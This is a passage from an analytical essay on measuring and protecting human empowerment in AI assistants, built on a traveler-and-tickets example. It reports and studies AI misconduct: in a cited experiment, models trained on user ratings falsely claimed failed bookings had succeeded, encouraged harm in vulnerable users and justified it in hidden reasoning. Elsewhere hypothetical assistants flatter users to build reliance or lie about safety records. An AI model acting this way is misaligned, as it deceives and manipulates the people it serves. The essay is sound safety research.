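Comparing a person's empowerment with what they could do alone seems the most natural test of whether an assistant helps. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses a version of this test for AI systems that only give advice, defining the loss as the difference between what the person could originally have attained alone, judged by their original goals, and what they can attain now. The baseline is in principle observable when people start using the system. But people lose skills they stop using, and Oberman leaves this change in the baseline to future work.

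Suppose the traveler has relied on the assistant for two years and has forgotten how to search for fares. Alone, they would now manage to book only one city. "The unaided person" could then mean three different things:

| Unaided traveler | Cities | Empowerment | Apparent gain with five cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they were two years ago | 4 | 2 bits | 0.32 bits |
| As they would be now if they had never had the assistant | 2 | 1 bit | 1.32 bits |
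| As they are now, if the assistant stopped working | 1 | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

The first version goes out of date because it leaves out higher fares and anything the traveler would have learned in two years. Updating it to the third version makes the problem worse, because the assistant appears to contribute more as the traveler becomes less able to manage alone. An assistant that maximized its apparent contribution would have a reason to let the traveler's skills fade.

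The second version is the fairest comparison, but nobody can observe it for a particular person. Researchers could estimate it by randomly giving the assistant to some people and not to others, although this becomes harder as fewer people go without an assistant.

Even the second version does not show dependence by itself, so the designer has to compare the second and third rows. While the assistant works, the traveler is 1.32 bits better off than if they had never had it. If it stopped, they would be 1 bit worse off. A single figure for the assistant's effect would leave out one of these facts. The third row is also easy to measure, for example by asking users to plan an occasional trip alone.

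The timing of the measurement matters too. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser has a fixed chance in each round of steering a person into a worse situation they can never leave. If the chance is 5 percent, the person has a 92 percent chance of being stuck there after 50 rounds. But someone estimating the loss on the first day, with a discount of 0.9 per round, would put it at only 31 percent of what the person could have had, because most of the harm comes late. Regularly checking what people can do alone would reveal a loss that a single forecast at the start understates.

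### Which baseline to use for which purpose

"Nothing at this step" is the best of these baselines for deciding whether to take a particular action, if the assistant simulates later effects and can stop safely. "Never acted" is more suitable for judging the assistant's overall effect on bystanders, because they did not ask for it and what matters is whether they would have been better off without it. The starting state works only where the assistant causes nearly all the changes, as in a closed warehouse, and where its task does not require permanent changes.

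An assistant may need two baselines for its own user. The "never acted" level could set a floor on the user's empowerment, and a penalty could apply to any loss compared with doing nothing at this step. Booking the hotel leaves the traveler well above the floor of 1 bit, so the assistant may consider it. At 0.2 per bit, the penalty for losing 0.68 bits is about 0.14, and the assistant books the hotel only if the booking is worth more than that to the task.

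## Restricting which outcomes and choices count

The size of a gain or loss in empowerment depends on which differences between outcomes count, as well as on the baseline. Suppose the traveler with eight refundable tickets can now also pick one of four seat colors. If each combination of city and color counts as a separate outcome, there are 32 outcomes, and the traveler's empowerment rises from 3 bits to 5, although nothing important has changed. A single flight with a choice of 16 seat colors would even score higher than the original eight tickets, at 4 bits compared with 3.

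### Choosing and weighting the variables

The most direct fix is to describe outcomes with fewer variables. If only the city counts, the 32 combinations reduce to eight outcomes and empowerment is 3 bits again. Researchers already make such choices when they set up experiments. For example, the Lunar Lander and Disempower-Grid studies counted only positions.

The drawback is that the assistant may sacrifice anything the description leaves out. Suppose it also earns a reward for saving money. If only the city counts, it will exchange the eight tickets for eight slightly cheaper ones on flights that land at 3 a.m. and cannot take a wheelchair, because the traveler loses nothing by its measure.

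Weights look like a compromise between counting a variable fully and ignoring it. Krakovna and colleagues write penalties for side effects in a general form that allows them:

$$d(s, s_{\text{base}}) = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(s_{\text{base}}) - V_x(s)\big)$$

Here $x$ ranges over things that might matter, such as reaching a particular state, $V_x$ is how well the agent can achieve $x$, $w_x$ is the weight of $x$, and $f$ turns the difference into a penalty. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. With 32 equally weighted combinations, losing Lisbon removes four and gives a penalty of 4/32 = 0.125. Losing blue seats on every flight removes eight and gives a penalty of 0.25, so the assistant would choose losing Lisbon over losing blue seats.

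Changing the weights of the 32 combinations doesn't solve this, because whatever the weights, losing a city removes an eighth of the total on average and losing a color removes a quarter. The designer has to attach weights to something broader than a single state, such as "be in Lisbon, in any seat". Attainable utility preservation allows this because one reward function can cover many states. With a weight of 1 for each city and 0.025 for each color, losing Lisbon counts 40 times as much as losing blue seats. But 1,024 luggage-tag designs at 0.025 each would together outweigh all eight cities, so the designer also needs to limit the total weight of each category.

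### Counting goals instead of states

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also counts goals rather than individual states, where each goal is a set of states. They require only that the list of goals has coverage, meaning that every state belongs to at least one goal. A person then always has at least one goal with a capability of 1, so power can't fall below 0 bits.

Coverage is a weak condition. All four of these lists cover every way the trip could end, but they give the same traveler different amounts of power:

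| Goals on the list | Number of goals | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive anywhere | 1 | 0 bits |
| Each city, in any seat | 8 | 3 bits |
| Each city and each color, as separate goals | 12 | 3.58 bits |
| Each combination of city and color | 32 | 5 bits |

One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms requires the inflation in the last row. If two situations don't affect each other, and every goal combines a goal from one with a goal from the other, a person's power must be the sum of their power in each. Being able to choose among four seat colors therefore adds exactly 2 bits to the power a person has from choosing a city.

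In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham advised against treating each final state as a goal, partly because the measure would behave badly when someone makes the world model more detailed. An appendix to the 2026 paper returns to the idea because a separate list of goals can distort the measure, through error or manipulation, if some goals appear in many more variations than others. Making every state a goal removes the list and simplifies the calculation. But the world model then determines which outcomes count, so a programmer who adds seat color to it gives every traveler 2 more bits.

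### Counting the choices a person actually makes

Effective empowerment seems to avoid the need to decide which outcomes and choices count, because the person's own behavior determines this. According to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, it empowers people to reach the states they want instead of all states. If a traveler chooses a city and takes whatever seat comes with it, their actions carry no information about the seat's color, so the available colors add nothing to their effective empowerment.

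However, the measure rewards variety in behavior, which may have little to do with importance. A traveler who always flies to Lisbon and clicks on a random seat color gets 0 bits for the city and 2 bits for the color. Options that people rarely use count for little. If the traveler cancels one trip in 1,000 because of illness, the option to cancel adds about 0.011 bits. An assistant that maximized this measure would give up the traveler's right to cancel in order to keep the choice of colors.

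The proof that effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum on average reward assumes that a person's possible rewards are spread evenly over states, so it also depends on how the designer describes those states. If the model distinguishes four seat colors on the Lisbon flight but none on the other seven flights, four of the 11 final states are in Lisbon. The proof then assumes that, on average, 36 percent of what people want is in Lisbon, instead of 12.5 percent.

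### Why unreliable options count for less

Another way to restrict the count is to discount options that may not work. The exponent $\zeta$ in Heitzig and Potham's formula does this, and they derive it from axioms:

1. Power depends on how many goals a person has at each level of capability, but not on which goals they are. It rises with each capability, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing. Together with an independence condition, this means that power must be some function of a sum, $\sum_g f(C_g)$.
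2. Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. For example, chances of 60 and 40 percent of reaching two cities must count for more than 50 percent each. The function $f$ therefore has to curve upward.
3. Multiplying all capabilities by the same discount must not change which of two situations ranks higher. This leaves only a power function, $f(C) = C^{\zeta}$, up to a constant factor. Because the function curves upward, $\zeta$ must be greater than 1.
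4. The rule that power adds up across independent situations then requires the logarithm.

The exponent is above 1 only because of the axiom in step 2 that reliability is worth more than variety. With the opposite axiom, the same argument would give an exponent between 0 and 1. The derivation shows how to apply a preference for reliability consistently, but it does not justify that preference.

Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting $\zeta$ to 2 appeals to symmetry. Someone who can choose among eight cities has 3 bits, and someone who goes to Lisbon whatever they do has 0. Someone whom chance sends to one of the eight cities has a capability of 1/8 for each. With an exponent of 2, the sum is 8 × 1/64 = 1/8, which gives −3 bits, as far below zero as full control is above it. (The score can be negative here because the example breaks the coverage condition by leaving out the starting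 state.)

Discounting unreliable choices does not stop trivial ones from inflating the score, because trivial choices are often the most reliable. For example, eight standby tickets that each work 80 percent of the time are worth about 2.36 bits, while six luggage-tag designs that are always in stock are worth 2.58 bits.

### How many options to offer

The exponent also limits how many options the assistant offers someone who makes mistakes. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the person picks one of $k$ options, each leading to a different outcome. The person is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, so a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The capability for each goal on the menu and the resulting power are:

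$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}, \qquad I = \log_2\big(k\,C^{\zeta}\big)$$

A longer menu includes more goals but makes each one harder to reach. Power is highest at about:

$$k = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is 6.4, and the best whole number is 6, so the assistant would offer the traveler six of the eight cities. An assistant that maximizes ordinary empowerment would offer as many as it could, because that measure does not account for mistakes.

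Heitzig and Potham present this as a way to avoid overwhelming people. But in their model, the shorter menu makes the traveler less likely to reach the city they want. The last column of this table is for a traveler who is assumed to be equally likely to want any of the eight cities.

| Cities on the menu | Chance of picking the right city if it is there | Power | Chance of getting the city they want |
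|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 22% |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 45% |
| 8 | 51% | 1.08 bits | 51% |

With six cities, there is a one-in-four chance that the right one is missing, which outweighs the gain in accuracy. With an exponent of 1, power would keep rising with every added city. So in this model, human error justifies the shorter menu only when combined with a preference for reliability. The model leaves out the time and effort of reading a long menu, which might be a better reason to shorten it.

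The model penalizes trivial options if the goals are combinations of city and color. Offering all 32 combinations at once lowers power from 1.08 bits to 0.25, because getting a red seat to Lisbon instead of a blue one counts as complete failure. If the goals are only cities, the colors make no difference. But the formula for menu size doesn't account for how important the options are, so six luggage tags score as well as six cities.

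### Can anyone count freedom without judging options?

Welfare economists and philosophers have long debated whether it is possible to measure freedom of choice by counting options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started the debate with three axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom, so a traveler who can fly only to Lisbon is as free as one who can fly only to Oslo.
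- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which set offers more freedom.

They proved that only ranking sets by their number of options satisfies all three. If Lisbon alone ranks equal to Oslo alone, then Lisbon and Athens together rank equal to Oslo and Athens together. Replacing options one at a time shows that all sets of the same size rank equally. A larger set always ranks higher than a smaller one, because it contains a set of the smaller one's size plus at least one more option. Empowerment ranks sets of fully reliable options in the same order, because it is the logarithm of the number of options, which rises with that number.

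Pattanaik and Xu called this principle naive. Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they took the proof as a sign that at least one axiom had to be rejected. Their counterexample closely resembles the one about seat colors. Under the axioms, a choice between a blue car and a red car offers as much freedom as a choice between a train and a red car.

In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) weakened the axioms to find out which one leads to ranking by the number of options. Even with weaker versions of the other two, the axiom about single options allows only this kind of ranking, perhaps with a cap beyond which more options add nothing. Foster concludes that only counting is left when the information about options is "unrealistically thin". Heitzig and Potham's first step has the same effect as the axiom about single options, because it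 ignores which goals a person can reach.

The main reply, associated with the economist Amartya Sen, is that freedom depends partly on what people prefer. Foster describes a version for someone whose preferences are not settled. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best under every preference the person might turn out to have. A choice of seat colors adds no freedom if none of the possible preferences depends on color. If only one preference is possible, as when an assistant is certain of a person's goal, only the best option matters. If every preference is possible, one set is sure to offer more freedom than another only if it contains all of the other's options and at least one more. A designer who wants to rank all sets without learning anything about preferences can count the options instead.

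Using people's actual preferences causes another problem, which Costella (2023) illustrates in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*. Bob wants to be a doctor rather than a farmer, but comes to prefer farming after a new government closes the medical schools. A ranking based on the new preferences shows no loss of freedom. Some philosophers would use the preferences a person could reasonably have, but they disagree about what is reasonable. Costella instead uses actual preferences to work out which options help people express what they care about. Costella's examples include choosing a job, a present and the color of one's curtains, so even the assumption that color is trivial may be wrong for some people.

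Others have tried to measure how different the options are. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed grouping similar options and counting the groups, which would reduce the 32 tickets to eight. But van Hees objects that this method treats all differences between groups as equal, and shows that it is hard to improve on. Suppose a person can choose vacations of one, two, three or four weeks, and a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest existing one.

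1. One week alone and four weeks alone offer equal freedom.
2. Add three weeks to both. It is further from one week than from four, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}.
3. Add two weeks to both. It is one week from the nearest option in each set, so {1, 2, 3} still offers more than {2, 3, 4}.
4. Start again but add two weeks first and then three. By the same reasoning, {2, 3, 4} now offers more than {1, 2, 3}, which is a contradiction.

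Van Hees gets similar contradictions from other ways of measuring the distance, but notes that theories with different assumptions avoid them.

Carter (2004), in *Choice, freedom, and freedom of choice*, argues that many of these disputes come from confusing freedom with freedom of choice. A person can be free to do something without having a choice, and can gain one kind of freedom without the other. A traveler with a single ticket is free to go to Lisbon but cannot choose among cities. Empowerment measures only the choice, so this traveler has 0 bits, the same as someone who can't leave home.

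The replies based on preferences and on differences both require an assistant's designer to make a judgment that empowerment was supposed to avoid, either about which preferences are possible or about which options are alike. This is still easier than guessing what one particular traveler wants, and a mistake may do less harm if the list of possible preferences is broad.

### Taking goals from a language model

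Heitzig and Potham suggest getting the list of goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. This would need statistical data about human goals but no data about the individual user, and they expect that to reduce the harm from wrong beliefs about that user. They have not tried it, but the ticket example suggests where it would help and where it could fail.

A list of goals based on how often people mention them would probably help with seat colors. People write far more about wanting to visit Lisbon than about wanting a blue seat on the plane, so the list would include the cities and leave out most of the colors.

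The same reliance on text could distort the count. Suppose the model lists five versions of the Lisbon goal, such as riding the trams and hearing fado, but only one goal for each of the other seven cities. The traveler then loses log₂(12/7) = 0.78 bits by giving up Lisbon but only 0.13 by giving up Oslo. The assistant would protect Lisbon because people have written about it in more detail, even if the traveler's family lives in Oslo. Merging similar goals would help, but the designer would again have to decide which goals are similar.

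Omissions could do more harm. A traveler who needs dialysis three times a week must be able to reach a clinic, but a list of common travel goals may leave this out. Coverage doesn't prevent the omission, because the goal "be in Lisbon" already includes the states in which the traveler is there but can't reach a clinic. The assistant could then exchange a ticket to a city with a suitable clinic for a ticket to a city without one, and the traveler's measured power would stay the same.

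Heitzig and Potham also warn that the list of goals could be "convenient" but inaccurate. For example, developers who judge an assistant by how much power it gives people have a reason to prefer lists full of goals that are easy to reach. Finalizing the list before measuring the assistant's performance would make it harder to choose goals for this reason.

Researchers could test the proposal by generating several lists with different models and prompts and recording how often the assistant's best action changes. Frequent changes would mean that what the assistant protects depends on the choice of model or prompt. But even similar lists could all omit the same goal, so researchers should also ask people with unusual needs which of their goals are missing.

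## Ruling out gains that come from changing the person

An assistant can raise a person's effective empowerment without giving them any new options. Suppose the traveler has refundable tickets to eight cities but likes only Lisbon and Oslo, and is equally likely to pick either. Their effective empowerment is 1 bit. The assistant then shows them flattering articles about the other six cities until they are equally likely to pick any of the eight. Their effective empowerment rises to 3 bits, although they hold the same tickets.

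The assistant has even more to gain from a traveler who loves Lisbon and would always choose it. This traveler has 0 bits of effective empowerment, and the assistant can raise that to 3 by making them stop caring where they go. Effective empowerment is lowest for people who know exactly what they want, so an assistant that maximizes it has a reason to make them less sure.

Ordinary empowerment stays at 3 bits in both cases, because it is calculated for the best possible way of choosing among the tickets. But it depends on which actions the person can take, which depends partly on their skills and beliefs. Suppose four of the tickets require an online check-in that the traveler doesn't know how to do. If the assistant teaches them, their empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. Suppose instead that the traveler can check in but refuses to fly with the airline that serves those four cities, because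 of its safety record. If the designer's model leaves out flights the traveler refuses to take, the assistant can gain the same extra bit by lying about the record.

Heitzig and Potham's measure of power has a similar weakness. It includes a model of how people act on what they know, so both the lesson and the lie can raise it. Nudging the traveler toward other cities doesn't change it, because it counts every goal on its list whether or not the person has that goal. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to teach useful skills and share information. To discourage it from misleading people about one another, they suggest penalizing the difference between what people believe others will do and what the assistant's model predicts. The penalty would not cover lies about anything else, such as an airline's safety record.

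### Finding the incentive in a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of the world an AI system has a reason to control. It has one kind of node for the system's decision, another for its score and a third for everything else, with arrows from causes to effects. In the ticket example, two routes lead from the decision to the score:

- assistant's action → tickets → traveler's choice → effective empowerment
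- assistant's action → preferences → traveler's choice → effective empowerment

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable exactly when a route runs from the decision through that variable to the score. Here both the tickets and the preferences meet this condition. The designer wants the assistant to improve the tickets and leave the preferences alone, so the repair has to cut the route through the preferences and keep the one through the tickets.

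### The path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a general way to do this. It is meant for what they call delicate variables, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. A person's preferences are a typical example, because few designers could say which preferences people ought to have. The method has five steps:

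1. Draw the causal diagram.
2. Mark the delicate variables.
3. Choose a default action, such as doing nothing, and estimate what value each delicate variable would have after it.
4. Score every possible action as if the delicate variables had those default values, while everything else responds as it normally would.
5. Take the action with the highest score.

If $U$ is the total reward, $Z$ the delicate variable, $a$ the action and $\bar{a}$ the default action, the assistant maximizes:

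$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad U(a, Z_a)$$

In the ticket example, the designer marks the traveler's preferences as delicate. Suppose the traveler has no tickets to Prague or Dublin but would like them as much as Lisbon and Oslo.

| What the assistant does | Actual effective empowerment | Score with preferences at their default |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Nudges the traveler to like all eight cities equally | 3 bits | 1 bit |
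| Adds tickets to Prague and Dublin | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Adds the tickets and nudges the traveler to like all ten equally | 3.32 bits | 2 bits |

Compared with doing nothing, the nudge now gains nothing and the new tickets gain 1 bit. This works only if the designer holds fixed how the traveler would choose from any set of tickets, rather than the choice itself. If the model fixed the choice at "Lisbon or Oslo", the tickets to Prague and Dublin would gain nothing either.

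Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. When the researchers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long way, because it scores the short way as if the person were still standing there.

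They then gave the agent a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step. If it accidentally pushed the person in, it took the short way, since the person was no longer on it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because the agent responds to the world as it is without having a reason to cause the change. The same behavior is more worrying when the delicate variable is someone's preferences. An assistant that accidentally makes a traveler indifferent between cities would treat that indifference as the new default at its next decision.

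### Choosing the default and drawing the right diagram

The designer has to choose the default, just as they have to choose a baseline for measuring a loss of empowerment. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The most principled is to simulate how the person's preferences would develop under a trustworthy default policy. If the designer can't do that, a simple rule for how preferences usually change may be good enough. The crudest is to hold preferences fixed at their current values, which is reasonable when they change slowly.

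A wrong diagram can leave the harmful route open. Suppose the designer treats the order of the ticket list as part of the tickets. The assistant could then shuffle the list before each decision so that a hurried traveler picks almost at random, which would raise the score through the permitted route. To prevent this, the designer has to know in advance that the order of a list influences people.

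Even with a correct diagram, experiments generally cannot measure the score for decisions that unfold over several steps. Suppose the assistant gets the traveler a ticket to Athens, and the trip gives them a taste for warm cities. The trip lies on the permitted route, because it determines where the traveler is, and also on the blocked route, because it changes what they like. Scoring the ticket requires knowing what would happen next to someone who has been to Athens but still has the tastes of someone who stayed home. Nobody can observe such a person, so the designer needs a simulator or additional assumptions about how people respond.

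### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change people does not guarantee they stay the same. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a simulation of recommender systems that choose articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing systems replaced the worst. The researchers marked users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable for a system to earn loyalty through good service.

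Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the default slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it. Accuracy did not drop noticeably, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Preferences changed somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random, and faster when the system was accurate, because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

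The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They think it may hold for political beliefs, which already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove it for a given system. I doubt it holds for an assistant that someone consults every day, because the assistant will affect what they know and like even if it has no incentive to.

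### Losing credit for teaching

Holding a person's behavior at its default also removes the credit for improving it. If the designer marks skills as delicate, the check-in lesson scores zero, just like the nudge. An assistant with anything else to do would then never give the lesson.

The designer could mark only preferences as delicate and leave skills and beliefs open. The assistant then gets credit for the extra bit from the lesson, but also for the one from the lie about the airline's safety record. The designer could also count changes in belief only when the new belief is true. This would rule out the lie, as long as the assistant can't fool whatever checks the facts. It would not rule out the flattering articles, which might be accurate but leave out everything unpleasant about the six cities. Deciding how much a traveler should hear about each city requires a judgment about fair persuasion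 that the diagram doesn't contain.

### Which changes are legitimate

The problem is harder for preferences than for facts. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what an AI should aim for when it can change how people judge its actions. In one example, an AI can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. An AI that adds up the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. An AI that uses only his original ratings will not expose him. But if he started out as a believer, that AI would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind.

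Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. Some led to undesirable influence, while others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. They group Farquhar and colleagues' method with objectives that judge results by the preferences a person would have developed without the AI. One drawback is that such an AI doesn't try to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

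A more surprising drawback is that the AI can still change the person's preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. Without the AI, he would never pursue the dream and would never lose it. An AI that judges by the preferences he would have without it encourages him to become a poet, and he ends up wishing he weren't one. The AI has no incentive to change what he wants, but the outcome it is trying to bring about changes it anyway.

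The most cautious objective in the comparison permits a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The objective would also rule out some influence that most people would welcome. Suppose a traveler who is terrified of flying rates the first session of a course for nervous flyers at −100, and afterwards rates every flight at +100. These numbers match Bob's, so an objective that depends only on the numbers must treat both cases alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective.

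The difference must then be in how the change came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral judgments shift over time. If someone's later choices reflect better-formed views, an AI that learns from them should give those choices more weight. If the shifts are noise, the AI should use methods that are robust to noise. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which is happening.

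*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for disempowerment in real conversations with AI systems, offers more concrete criteria. A change of values counts as genuine learning if the person reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. Helping someone put into words a value they already held is also acceptable. A designer could use these criteria to decide which changes earn credit, but the criteria depend partly on how the person feels afterwards, and successful manipulation can produce the same feelings. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than holding her to her plan. She ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

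Limiting the amount of influence avoids some of these judgments. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting which policies an AI may use, including by limiting how far they may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Such a limit is easier to state than a definition of manipulation. But a limit on only the size of the shift would treat teaching and lying the same when their effects are equally large.

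### How reliance on advice grows

Oberman works out what limits on influence can achieve when an AI can only give advice. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes from round to round:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\eta$ is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor $1-\varepsilon_t$ slows the growth of reliance as the person comes to follow nearly all the advice.

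The adviser wants approval. It can answer as helpfully as possible, which builds no reliance, or send a more flattering and slightly less useful message. The flattering message costs $c$ in approval now. But people who already defer to an adviser question its answers less, so each unit of reliance adds $\alpha$ to the approval in every later round. Building reliance is thus an investment, and it pays only if the adviser is patient enough. If approval in the next round is worth $\gamma$ times as much as approval now, the adviser starts to build reliance when $\gamma$ is above:

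$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c\,(1-\delta)}$$

In Oberman's example, $c$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 1, $\eta$ is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold is about 0.909. An adviser with a patience of 0.95 is above it. If reliance faded by 5 percent per round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the same adviser would always give the helpful answer.

The length of the relationship matters as much as patience. If reliance returns to zero at the end of each session, a flattering message in the first round carries a penalty of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in each later round. In a 15-round session, the gains from the 14 later rounds total 0.097 after discounting, which is less than the penalty. In a 16-round session, they total 0.102. The best adviser therefore builds reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round sessions, although nothing about the adviser has changed.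 With no limit on the session, it would flatter the person for 64 rounds, until they followed its advice about 47 percent of the time. With a patience of 0.99, it would continue until they followed its advice about 90 percent of the time.

Oberman's adviser maximizes approval, not empowerment. A hybrid assistant would have the same incentive if its task reward came from user ratings and users rated it higher the more they relied on it.

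### Caps and memory resets

Oberman compares three safeguards:

| Safeguard | Removes the incentive to build reliance? | Limits reliance? | Undoes earlier steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the person's reliance once, at launch | No | No | No |
| A permanent cap on reliance | Not while there is room to grow below the cap | Yes | No |
| A regular memory reset | Yes, if sessions are short enough | Not necessarily | No |

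The launch check fails because the conversation changes what the check measures. Checking every message for how much it sways the person doesn't help either, since a flattering message can recommend what the person was already going to do. Such a message has no visible effect on that decision but makes the person more likely to follow the next recommendation.

A cap has to come from outside the conversation. For example, the designer could have the assistant withhold its recommendation on four trips out of five, so the traveler can follow it at most 20 percent of the time. The assistant may still build reliance up to that level, and the cap blocks good advice as well as bad.

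A reset works by making the relationship too short for building reliance to be worthwhile to the adviser. But the calculation assumes that reliance returns to zero, and erasing the assistant's memory does not erase the traveler's habits. If the traveler comes back each time already following 40 percent of the advice, the adviser has considerable influence from its first message. A reset also fails to limit reliance if an adviser can build it quickly. With an $\eta$ of 0.3 instead of 0.01, reliance could reach 99 percent within a 15-round session.

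If the adviser persuades the traveler to give up seven of their eight tickets, neither a cap nor a reset restores the tickets, and neither prevents people from losing skills they no longer use. The model also leaves out changes in what the person wants, so it covers a traveler who stops checking the advice but not one who stops caring about Lisbon.

A path-specific objective could remove the incentive without limiting the session. The designer would mark reliance as delicate and calculate approval as if the adviser had given only helpful answers. The flattering message would then lose 0.1 and gain nothing, however long the session. But the designer would have to estimate how much of each rating comes from reliance, which is difficult when satisfied people and dependent people give the same high scores.

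### Why a short horizon is not enough

A related approach is to stop the assistant from planning ahead. *MONA* (2025) applies the diagram test to an agent that considers only each action's immediate reward and approval score. This agent has an incentive to control the current state and its current rewards, but not later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent that learns from rewards has an incentive to control those too. An adviser built this way would have no reason to make a person rely on it now to gain reward 15 rounds later.

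A system that plans only one step ahead could still influence people in ways that increase its reward immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. The one-step system always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Shortening the horizon therefore removes some harmful incentives but creates others.

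### What models learn from user feedback

The best evidence that AI systems learn to influence people in this way comes from language models trained on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played these users in conversations of only one or two exchanges, which began from about 128,000 different prompts.

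One of the tasks resembles the ticket example. A user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In other tasks it encouraged users to take drugs or steal when they would reward it, left out the risks when they asked for advice, and agreed with extreme political views. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

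In the therapy task, the researchers then made only 2 percent of users vulnerable, meaning those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the others appropriate advice. Tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. An average over all users would therefore be a poor check on whether an assistant manipulates people.

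The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in safety training data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75 percent of the total. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model trained with this filter stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, which is harder to detect. The filter blocked one way of getting a good rating but left the incentive to influence the user.

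Williams and colleagues also let a model from the therapy task write out hidden reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so asking a model whether its influence is legitimate may not reveal much.

These models were trained to get good ratings, and no comparable experiment seems to exist for an assistant that maximizes empowerment. The feedback was also simulated, and in some tasks deliberately unrealistic. Williams and colleagues reply that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward such behavior. No independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest support Williams and colleagues cite is a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

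## Letting requests and consent override empowerment

An assistant that doesn't try to change a traveler's preferences can still refuse to act on them, as the empowerment maximizer does with the non-refundable ticket to Lisbon. The most direct fix is to have the assistant follow the traveler's request even when doing so reduces the traveler's empowerment.

The best argument for letting requests and consent override empowerment is an example in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, in which a couple has fewer vacation options after having a child. Nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop them from having one. The empowerment measure is right that the couple loses options, but the assistant shouldn't treat that loss as a reason to interfere. Giving empowerment a different weight in the objective wouldn't fix this, because no designer can say how much empowerment a child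 is worth to a particular couple. An override leaves that judgment to the couple.

### Four rules for handling a request

- **Obey every request.** The assistant buys the ticket to Lisbon as soon as the traveler asks.
- **Obey after confirmation.** It buys the ticket once the traveler has repeated the request.
- **Let a request waive the floor for one decision.** It normally respects the empowerment floor, but sets it aside for this purchase.
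- **Treat silence as refusal.** If the assistant suggests the ticket and the traveler doesn't answer, it keeps the eight refundable ones.

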